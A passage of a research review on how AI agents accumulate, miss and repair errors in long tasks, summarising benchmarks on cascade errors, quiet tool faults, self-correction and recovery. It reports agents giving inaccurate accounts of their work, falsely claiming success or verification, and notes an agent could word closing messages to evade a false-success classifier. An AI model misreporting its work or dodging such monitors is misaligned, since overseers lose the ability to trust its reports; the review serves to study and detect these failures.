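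Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, while the strongest models mainly altered it. Alterations are harder to notice than deletions. If an agent deletes one of a boat company's 40 bookings, the company can count the rows and find only 39, but a wrong date leaves the count unchanged.

### What tools changed

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out each edited file in full, so they could introduce an error into any line, even one unrelated to the instruction. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a basic harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the harness, although tools that change only the relevant lines ought to reduce the risk of such errors. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without them, while GPT-4.1 scored 40.4 with tools and 49.5 without them.

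One likely reason is that the models didn't use the tools in the most helpful way. GPT-4.1 made only 10% of its edits by running code, and usually wrote the file out itself. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, and having tools hurt its performance less. The harness also made the models read two to five times as much input, and models often do worse with longer inputs. The researchers had also left out edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, which limited the benefit of having tools.

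Microsoft, which employs all three researchers, published a clarification in May 2026. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and the harness as simplified, unlike products built for a particular kind of work. It adds that such products can limit the damage with checks and specialized tools. This is plausible, but the post includes no measurements of how much they help.

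The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. If progress has continued at anything like that pace, a loss of one quarter probably overstates the damage the best current models would do on the same test.

### When each request depends on earlier results

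The edits in DELEGATE-52 depend on each other only through the damage they leave behind. In much office work, by contrast, each result becomes the basis for the next. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of work with 68 data-analysis tasks. Each task has an average of 33 questions about a set of data files. The agent answers them by writing code in a notebook, a program that keeps every table and variable from one question to the next.

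The questions keep changing the definitions the agent should use. One might define "high-activity users" as people with at least 10 sessions. A later question raises the threshold to 20 for the rest of the analysis, another asks what the result would be with a threshold of 5 for that answer only, and another returns to the original 10. The agent therefore has to remember several versions of the same table and know which one applies to each question.

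Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the five models, with an average accuracy of 48%. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Accumulated errors don't explain the whole drop, because later questions are often harder. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 44% on questions that introduced something new and 22% on questions that returned to an earlier version of the analysis.

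The causes of the wrong answers are more informative. Besides ordinary mistakes in coding, planning, statistics or following instructions, Xu and colleagues defined three that are specific to long tasks:

- A context memory error means that the agent failed to recall or use relevant information from earlier in the task. At the boat company, it might forget the limit of eight bookings per sailing.
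- A state management error means that it chose, updated or restored the wrong version of something. It might keep using the company's old list after receiving a corrected one.
- A cascade error means that the agent did the current step correctly but started from an earlier wrong result, as it did at bookings 14, 22 and 31.

Together, these three types of error made up between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of each model's wrong answers. Cascade errors were the most common of the three, and context memory errors were less frequent. The agents apparently had less trouble finding old information than working out which version was correct and still in force.

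The agents made all of these errors themselves. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, labelled 3,207 wrong answers, and people who relabelled 200 of them without seeing its choices agreed with it 82% of the time. Codex also had correct code for every question, which makes it easier to tell whether an answer went wrong at that point or earlier. One wrong table near the start of a task can make ten later answers wrong, even if each uses the table correctly. Because such cascade errors are common, accuracy late in a task is a poor measure of how often the agent makes new mistakes.

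Agents also took fewer steps per question as the tasks went on, with the average falling by 4.3 between the early and late parts of a task. Xu and colleagues infer that the agents explored and verified less, which would make early errors more likely to survive. That may be right, but they didn't count checks, and an agent that has already loaded the data and built its main tables also needs fewer steps to answer a question. Taking more steps didn't guarantee better results either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170 steps per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 69, but GPT-5.4 was about two percentage points more accurate.

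### Clearing the notebook halfway through

If wrong tables in the notebook cause later errors, deleting them might help. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 by clearing the notebook once during each task. The agent lost all its variables and intermediate results but kept its history, so it could rebuild whatever it needed. They cleared the notebook at turn 2, 4, 6 or 15, using a rule that selects turn 15 for a task of average length. They compared accuracy on the remaining questions with accuracy in an ordinary run of the same task.

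The reset helped slightly when the ordinary run's accuracy on those questions was below 70%, but did substantial harm when it was above 70%. Xu and colleagues conclude that clearing the notebook removes corrupted results but also destroys good ones.

The harm to good runs is plausible, because the agent had to rebuild correct tables and could make mistakes. The benefit to poor runs is less certain. The researchers sorted tasks by the accuracy of the ordinary run, then measured the gain against that same run. Chance will have lowered some of those scores and raised others, so even without a reset, a second attempt would tend to do better on tasks with low scores and worse on tasks with unusually high ones. Running each task twice without a reset would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

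This kind of reset also leaves mistakes in the agent's history, including those in its old code. An agent that copies a faulty definition from that code will build the same wrong table again. If someone restored the boat company's original bookings and told the agent to repeat its earlier commands, booking 9 would end up on 21 June again.

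## Why agents miss their own errors

Tools mostly report whether a command ran, so an agent that relies on those reports will miss a wrong command that ran successfully. When the boat company's agent sent the wrong date for booking 9, the tool returned "Booking 9 updated". The only sign of trouble came at booking 36, when the agent sent the right date and the tool rejected it.

### Loud and quiet failures

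A tool failure is loud if the tool returns an explicit error message, and quiet if it returns something that looks normal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into the tools of six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families to measure how much this difference matters. The models attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel-booking service, in 1,920 runs, each with one fault or none.

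Three of the faults were loud: the tool timed out, was reported as unavailable, or rejected the call as if someone had renamed a parameter. In the quiet fault, the tool ran correctly but returned a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told which runs contained a fault.

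Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as the same model's run without the fault. This avoids blaming the fault when the model would have failed the task anyway. But two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the recovery rates should be compared with 63.3%, not 100%.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a clean run |
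|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value returned | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed all three loud faults about equally often, although each called for a different response. They noticed the wrong value much less often (58.8%), and even this rate may overstate how well they detect it, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the runs where the call had worked.

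Only the unavailable tool clearly lowered recovery. Kraishan attributes this to retries being unable to restore a lost tool. But Kraishan also reports that later calls worked normally, so some agents may have believed the error message and never tried the tool again.

The wrong value hardly affected recovery because the environment was still correct. The harm was more likely to appear in what the agent told the user. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the harm from missing an error like the one in booking 9, where the environment was wrong. That error is also harder to notice, because the receipt contained nothing false. A corrupted value may look odd, such as a fuel level higher than the car's tank can hold.

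Reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10 points more often. Their recovery rates were about the same. Part of the gap in noticing problems may come from how it was measured, because an agent that noticed a problem and acted on it without comment was counted as having missed it.

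Kraishan also told two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed quiet faults in 59.6% of runs with this instruction and 60.6% without it. An agent can follow the instruction and still accept a plausible number if it has nothing to compare the number with.

### When nothing prompts the agent

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed a similar divide when agents got into trouble by themselves. The researchers placed 14 agents, each with a different model but the same harness, in a shared survival game for seven hours. The agents had to find food, make tools, build shelters and explore dungeons, and the results of their actions persisted.

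Every agent that ran out of food eventually fed itself, and every agent that tried to build on an invalid site eventually found a valid one, but these recoveries involved a lot of wasted effort. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, received 468 rejections for invalid sites.

Agents did worse on steps that didn't trigger an error message when skipped. The game's guide explained how to build a 37-piece shelter and, on the same page, how to add a door lock, which needed only two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents completed the shelter, but only three fitted the lock. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on once the game's counter reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter, which didn't include the lock, kept the agents focused on the pieces.

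This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single run. The agents set most of their own goals, so they may have left a door unlocked on purpose. Missing a step is also not quite the same as doing one wrong. But the boat company's agent could make a similar mistake if it treated 40 success messages as proof that it had finished.

### False success

An agent that misses an error may tell the user that the task is complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures it in tau2-bench, a test where agents help simulated customers with flights, shopping and phone service. A program checks the final state of the environment, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent claims. The errors arose naturally in public runs of eight model families.

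Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's final message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". In about 36% of the failures, the agent claimed success. In 44%, it admitted failure, handed over to a person or asked whether to proceed. The rest were unclear. This sorting matched human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

These figures are shares of failed runs. False successes made up only about 6% of all runs, and if every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false. That may still be too many for a company that doesn't check them.

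The category probably mixes two problems. One agent may report a refund it never issued, while another reports a refund it did issue, but for the wrong amount. Their closing messages contain the same phrases. Comparing each message with the agent's commands would reveal the first error but not the second. The second agent is in the same position as the boat company's agent.

The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model often wrote out reasons why the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was much lower in phone service (3%) than in flights (45%) or shopping (about 47%). In phone service, the simulated customer could check the state independently, which may have stopped agents from claiming success too early. But that domain had only 15 false successes and differs from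 the others in many ways.

Advani examined 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld in which the agent had recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when it finished. Agents had recorded success in 75.8% of them. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded agent designs that recorded success every time. Agents that wrongly recorded success had often run many commands that read data and none that changed it.

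Newer models make similar claims. In one of the STAGE-Claw runs that Liang and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-V4-Pro claimed to have verified some web addresses, but its tool use showed no sign that it had. It had also failed to create the notes and calendar entries the task required.

### Detecting a false claim

Companies often ask a second language model to read a trajectory and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several prompts. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The best judge scored 0.64. Giving judges the full specification of the correct result didn't help. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

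A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the closing message did much better than the judges, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Reviewing the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the reviewed runs would be false alarms.

Much of this advantage came from training on labelled examples from the same domains. When Advani trained the classifier on flights and tested it on shopping, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67, close to the best judge's score. An agent that learned to write different closing messages might also evade the classifier.

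The paper reports an even wider gap on AppWorld, where the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but that comparison is misleading. All the AppWorld runs had failed, and the test was to distinguish agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would have scored only 0.5. The classifier was predicting whether the agent had claimed success, which the agent had already recorded in the database.

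### The same error from a different author

An agent rereading its own history has much the same evidence as these judges, except that the history is its own work. In 2025, *Self-Correction Bench* tested whether that matters by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, a user asked for the sum of 1 and 1 and added that the answer was 3. In the other, that wrong answer was inserted at the start of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue from there. One model corrected the user but ended its own reply without correcting the error.

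The benchmark defines a model's blind spot by comparing how often it reaches the right answer in the two versions:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer after an error in their own reply than after the same error from a user. At that rate, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would reach it only about 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply.

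The effect on natural errors was smaller, or at least harder to demonstrate. When the benchmark presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Besides the difference in authorship, a model starts a new reply after a user's error but is already in the middle of one after its own. An agent usually starts a new reply at each step, so its situation falls between the two.

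The audit experiment by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, more closely resembled an agent's situation. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the planted claim under each label.

| Model and subject | Own reasoning only | Also a user message | Also a tool response | Also stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
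| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Each row covers at most 30 questions, all chosen because the model had previously continued without correcting the error. The figures therefore overstate how often models ignore their own errors in general, but they can still be compared across labels.

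Repeating the claim also draws the model's attention to it. To separate this effect from that of the label, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, which raised the rejection rate by only 7 percentage points. Marking the repeated claim with brackets or a neutral tag raised the rate from 17% to 33–40%, well below the 70% for stored memory. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

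A model can still accept a wrong claim labelled as coming from outside if it is told to trust the source. On mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-72B had previously answered correctly, it adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. When Chen and colleagues told the model to treat stored memory as true, it adopted the claim from memory 70% of the time.

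*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that agents gave up correct answers far more often when a false finding came as a quotation from a radiologist than when it came from a tool. The attributed source may not explain the whole difference, because the agents had called the tool but had not requested the quotation.

### Role, training and evidence

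These results support three explanations for why agents miss their own errors: the role attached to a message, a lack of corrections in training data, and a lack of outside evidence. The first two are compatible, because training could have taught models to respond differently to different roles.

Experiments that change only the label directly support the role explanation. *Self-Correction Bench* also examined the internal activity of two small models, comparing each model's activity when an error was presented as its own with its activity when the same error was presented as a user's. Shifting a model's activity towards the pattern seen with a user's error made it correct its own errors more often.

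The training explanation is that developers turn language models into assistants using examples that mostly show polished answers. *Self-Correction Bench* counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several public datasets. A typical example in the ordinary datasets contained none, while typical examples in two large datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Those examples differ from ordinary ones in other ways, but the paper attributes a large share of the improvement to the corrections.

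Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the 14 models' average blind spot by 89% without any training, so the models already had some ability to correct themselves. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, gained relatively little from the labels in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Since most current agents use reasoning models, these two explanations probably matter less now than they did for the chatbots of 2025.

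Agents can also miss errors because they lack evidence. In both sets of experiments, a model could find the error by redoing the arithmetic or the logic, but Gemini CLI had to check the disk to find out whether its folder existed. The history may even record the agent's request incorrectly. As *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out, software between the model and the tool can change a command without leaving any trace in the trajectory, so anyone who reads the trajectory will blame the model.

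An agent may miss an error even when it already has the evidence. In booking 9, the company's list was in the agent's history all along, but nothing prompted the agent to check it again. A better-trained reasoning model might check it unprompted. In the Gemini CLI case, the agent would also need to make a new observation.

### Reading the state back

An agent usually gets that observation from a read-back, which means querying the environment after a change to see what is there. Read-backs are especially useful when a tool returns an ambiguous error. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), for example, an agent has to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment goes through, but the tool returns a server error.

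| The agent's response | If the payment failed | If the payment went through |
|---|---|---|
| Retry immediately | Paid once | Paid twice |
| Stop and report the error | Never paid | Paid once |
| Read the payments, then decide | Paid once, after a retry | Paid once |

Only the read-back results in one payment in both cases. Models differ in how much they need this check. When Pakhomov and colleagues replaced a success message with a false error message, Claude Sonnet 5 became much more likely to duplicate something already in the database, while GPT-5.5 showed no clear change.

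*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a check after each tool call that can return "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" is necessary because some systems take time to show a change. An agent that treats a delay as a failure may send the same payment again.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* provides a way to estimate the cost. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers an agent that checks its work every $k$ steps and, if it finds an error, undoes those $k$ steps and tries again. For a task of $n$ steps, the expected cost is

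$$C(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k+c)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step and $c$ is the cost of a check relative to the cost of a step. The table applies the formula to the boat company's 40 bookings with an error rate of 1%. Without checks, the cost would be 40 steps.

| How often the agent checks | If a check costs as much as a step | If a check costs a tenth of a step |
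|---|---|---|
| After every booking | 81 steps | 44 steps |
| Every 4 bookings | 52 steps | 43 steps |
| Every 10 bookings | 49 steps | 45 steps |
| Once, at the end | 61 steps | 60 steps |

A read-back takes about one step if the agent requests it itself, so checking every booking roughly doubles the work. A harness that ran the query automatically could make each check much less work. The formula applies only if errors are independent, checks are always right, and the agent can undo rejected work without extra work. If the booking tool e-mails customers immediately, checking after every booking is more useful than the table shows, because fewer wrong e-mails go out before the agent stops.

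### What a read-back still misses

Agents can check the state of a system and still reach the wrong conclusion. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examined 21 false reports that a task was complete. In six cases, the agent had looked for the result, found nothing and reported success anyway. In four, it had mistaken the total for the surrounding directory for that of the file it was supposed to check. Only one false report came from an agent that had not read anything back.

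A correct reading can also go out of date. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), a program outside the agent's reach reintroduced a database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed after a test write succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. A second check a few seconds later would probably have exposed the problem.

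Some checks themselves cause damage, for instance by leaving test data in a live database. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) recommends running such checks on a copy where possible, then inspecting the final result again.

Booking 9 would pass any check that reads the database back and compares it only with the agent's own command. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions that warn a reviewing model about repeating the agent's mistake in this way. The instructions also warn against accepting a weaker test that a wrong answer could pass, such as confirming that all 40 bookings have a date.

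*StateAct* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's result against the task. When the agent declares the task finished, a separate verifier receives only the original instructions and access to the machine. It can't see the agent's history or explanation, so the agent's confidence can't affect its check. If the verifier finds a problem, it sends the agent back to fix it, up to three times.

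Such a verifier should find the wrong dates for bookings 9, 14, 22 and 31. But it might still accept 22 June for booking 36, unless it works out that four of the bookings filling the 21 June sailing don't belong on it.

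## How often agents repair their own errors

The simple model with repair used a 20% chance of repairing an error at each step only as an example. In October 2026, Duan and colleagues published data on how often agents actually repair their errors.

### Marking 1,403 errors

The ReInBench dataset covers 1,259 trajectories with 1,403 errors, all caused by the agents themselves. Of these trajectories, 986 come from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 attempted largely the same 358 OSWorld tasks. In the other 273 trajectories, GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites.

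The annotators recorded up to three points for each error. Onset is the step where the error first appears. Recognition is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or does something clearly aimed at correcting it. Recovery is the first step whose observed state meets a condition written for that error. In the flight search, for example, the condition could be that the airline's search page is open again. Several failed attempts to repair something count as one error, but repeating the mistake after a confirmed repair counts as a new error.

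Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated the trajectories separately. Three researchers then checked every annotation and reviewed the whole trajectory together when the models disagreed. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, so they may have overlooked errors that both models missed. Those errors are likely to be hard to notice, such as a plausible wrong date, and agents tend to miss them too. If so, the true repair rate is lower than the measured one.

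### About half of the errors, and mostly at once

Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The last column of the table combines each model's error rate with its repair rate.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
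| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and so left slightly fewer unrepaired. The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret because the web tasks used a different model and harness. The web trajectories also had no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence to confirm a repair.

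The choice of tasks doesn't explain the difference between the two Claude models. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. All the models in ReInBench date from 2025 or early 2026, and the newer Claude model's rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the older one's, so the best current models probably repair a larger share of their errors than these models did.

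When agents repaired an error, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps after onset on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Where the annotators could identify when an agent recognized its error, this was typically about one step after onset, while the time taken to correct the error varied more. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent got back on course without showing that it had noticed anything wrong. The slowest repairs took 78 steps on a desktop task and 48 on a web task.

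These medians cover only the errors that agents repaired. Agents repaired 54.8% of desktop errors, at least half of them within two steps, so they fixed at least about 27% of all desktop errors that quickly.

The same numbers are evidence against the simple model in which an error has the same chance of repair at every step. A median repair time of two steps implies a chance of about 29% per step. At that rate only 3% of errors would survive for ten steps, but 45% of desktop errors remained when the run ended. Some will have arisen too late for the agent to fix, but that could explain so many only if most errors arose within a few steps of the end. It seems more likely that agents fix some errors almost immediately and others hardly ever. If so, an error that has already lasted ten steps is probably one that agents rarely fix, and the simple model overestimates how often agents repair errors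 in long tasks.

### Repair and task completion

In 727 of the runs, the agent made at least one error, and the evaluation recorded whether it completed the task.

| Errors repaired in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Differences in task difficulty could explain why runs with full repair succeeded three times as often as the others. Suppose half the runs are on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and repair has no effect on success. On easy tasks, the agent repairs everything in 80% of runs and completes 70% of the tasks. On hard tasks, it repairs everything in 20% of runs and completes 10% of the tasks. Runs with full repair would then succeed 58% of the time and the others 22%, which is close to what Duan and colleagues found.

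Repair almost certainly helps, since an agent can't deliver correct work with a damaging error still in it, but the table doesn't show how much. It also doesn't show that partial repair is useless, because a run needs at least two errors to appear in the "some" row but only one to appear in the "none" row. The runs with partial repair therefore probably went worse from the start. The 20.6% of runs that succeeded without any repair show that many errors are harmless.

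After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what it learned from the earlier repair. However, this result has a similar problem, because the comparison includes only agents that had already repaired one error. Those agents had shown they could fix that type of error, so their success rate on it would be higher even if they had learned nothing.

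To measure the effect of repair, researchers have to put agents in the same faulty state and vary what happens next. Two recent benchmarks start agents from a chosen error but define success very differently.

### Testing recovery by replaying the rest of the task

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied a method called ReTRACE to desktop tasks. Under ReTRACE, an agent has recovered only if it returns the computer to the state it was in before the error. Getting the task back on course another way doesn't count.

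Comparing screenshots from before an error and after the recovery can't confirm that the agent repaired the damage, because a screenshot shows only part of the environment state. Suppose the boat company's agent has the page for booking 9 open, changes booking 5 to the wrong date, and returns to the page for booking 9. The screen looks the same as before, but booking 5 still has the wrong date.

ReTRACE therefore checks what happens if the original task continues from the recovered state:

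1. An agent completes a task. The researchers replay its exact actions three times and keep the run only if every replay succeeds, which removes tasks where the outcome depends on chance.
2. They choose a step in the run as the target and replay the actions up to that point. They then prompt the same model to go off course on purpose, usually for one step in the short version of the test and five in the long one.
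3. The agent gets a limited number of steps to recover.
4. A program replays the remaining actions of the original run.

If $\hat{s}$ is the state the agent leaves behind, and $a_k, \dots, a_T$ are the remaining actions, the agent has recovered when

$$\Phi\big(\mathcal{T}(\hat{s};\, a_k, \dots, a_T)\big) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{o} \approx o_k$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ carries out the actions, and $\Phi$ is the benchmark's own program for checking whether the task succeeded. The second condition requires the screenshot after recovery, $\hat{o}$, to match the target screenshot, $o_k$, almost perfectly.

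In the boat example, the replay starts at booking 9 and never touches booking 5, so the final check detects the wrong date. If the agent had put the wrong date on booking 9, the first replayed command would overwrite it and the agent would pass. That is reasonable, because the error can no longer affect the task. But an agent that had deleted an unrelated file would also pass, because the final check covers only the bookings.

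Bang and colleagues asked 12 people to judge 150 cases in which ReTRACE disagreed with another method, 50 for each of three methods. People sided with ReTRACE in 63% of its disagreements with screenshot matching, 82% of those with replay alone, and 54% of those with GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. The last figure is little better than chance in a sample of 50. The study is also a weak test of whether replay finds hidden damage, because the instructions told people to rely mainly on visual similarity, and they couldn't see hidden damage.

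### Agents left to continue, and agents told to restore

In one condition, which Bang and colleagues call implicit recovery, the agent continued its task after the injected error without being told that anything was wrong. The table shows how often it restored the earlier state on OSWorld tasks.

| Model | Up to 2 steps allowed | Up to 10 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
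| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The table doesn't support Bang and colleagues' broad conclusion that current agents have neither the ability nor the tendency to recover by themselves. The test scores agents on the state they end up in, so an agent that undid the error in one step and then did nine steps of useful work would fail, because its screen would no longer match the target. This probably explains why the three general-purpose models at the top did worse with more steps. The flight-search agent in ReInBench would also have failed, although it resumed its search successfully. The agents weren't asked to put everything back exactly as it was and stop there, and the low rates show that they rarely did.

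In the explicit condition, the agent received a screenshot of the target state and an instruction to restore it. In most versions, it also received its earlier history or a summary of how it had reached the target. Success rose by an average of 18 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tests, with the largest gains for the general-purpose models. Some of this gain must come from telling the agent where to stop, but the result still shows that these models can often undo an error when someone points it out and specifies the state to restore.

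EvoCUA-32B, which was trained specifically to operate computers, improved much less. Given a summary of the target state, it restored that state in at most 4.4% of short OSWorld tests under any of four settings, but in 14% to 20% of tests on Windows tasks. Bang and colleagues suggest that training a model only on runs that move forward may weaken its ability to go back. That is possible, but a comparison of five models that differ in many other ways can't establish it.

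### What restoring did for task success

Bang and colleagues also added recovery to complete runs, which contained the agents' own errors rather than injected ones. A separate language model checked each step, and when it detected an error, the agent's own model had up to ten steps to restore an earlier state. The agent then continued from that state, with the steps after that point removed from its history.

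| Model | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

The effects are small, and with only two runs per condition, most of them could be due to chance. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B ran three times with each of four kinds of context, and success rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points. Even the largest gain may not come from recovery alone, because the agent also had a cleaner history and the recovery steps didn't count towards its 50-step limit.

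A failed recovery can plausibly do harm, because the agent may then act as if the recovery had worked. In one run, a terminal window covered the document after the attempted recovery, but the agent scrolled to find a font as though the font menu were still open.

Perfect restoration seems more useful. In another experiment, the researchers took 83 OSWorld runs that EvoCUA-32B had failed, restored an earlier state by replaying the agent's saved actions, and let it try again. Resuming partway through worked better than starting the task over, though the advantage had shrunk by the fifth attempt. An agent that resumes just before its error doesn't have to repeat the steps it already got right, so it can't make new mistakes in them.

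### Taking over after another agent's error

Most users care more about whether an agent completes the task than whether it restores an earlier state. GUI-RobustEval measures whether agents can complete the task after an error. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents. Experts located the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. For each of the 1,216 test cases, the harness replays a run through the wrong action and as many as five of the steps that followed, then hands control to the agent being tested.

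The errors are "policy-induced", meaning they came from an agent's own choices and not from researchers disturbing the environment. But most of the tested models have to deal with errors that a different agent made, and the harness rewrites the history in the new agent's format.

The table shows how often agents completed the task when they took over one step or five steps after the wrong action. The last column shows how often an agent acknowledged the error in its first thought after taking over.

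| Agent | Completed, 1 step later | Completed, 5 steps later | Acknowledged the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 46.1% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 44.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 37.2% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS1.5-7B | 34.2% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT 5.1 alone | 16.5% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

Success was 5 to 15 percentage points lower after five steps on the wrong path than after one. Bu and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The environment has moved further from the goal, and the history contains more steps that build on the mistake. They also tested a depth of zero, but this comparison leaves it out because the paper describes it both as the state just after the wrong action and as the state before it.

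Noticing an error was not enough to complete the task. GPT 5.1 acknowledged about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right place on the screen to click, but it completed the task almost three times as often with Jedi-7B. Trouble operating the screen evidently held GPT 5.1 back when it worked alone, and would have done so on these tasks even without an error.

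Agents didn't always have to acknowledge the error at once to complete the task, either. Averaged over all depths, GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B completed 40% of the tasks but acknowledged only 35% of the errors. Some agents may have noticed the error later, and others may have recovered without noticing it, as in the 172 ReInBench repairs with no visible sign of recognition.

Success also depended on the kind of error. Averaged over five strong agents, the success rate was 45% after a typing error, 43% after a click on the wrong button, 23% after a wrong value, and 13% after work on the wrong file or range of cells. A wrong button usually opens something unexpected, whereas a wrong value, like the slip at booking 9, tends to be a quiet error. These differences are only indicative, because the error types came from different tasks and some were rare.

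The completion rates can't be compared directly with the 54.8% repair rate in ReInBench. Bu and colleagues collected errors only from failed runs, which leaves out most of the errors that agents fixed straight away. Completing a whole task is also harder than repairing one error.

### Waiting or intervening

A harness that detects an error can let the agent continue, warn it, or undo its last action. Stepping in will often be unnecessary if agents repair about half of their errors unaided, and it can also do harm.

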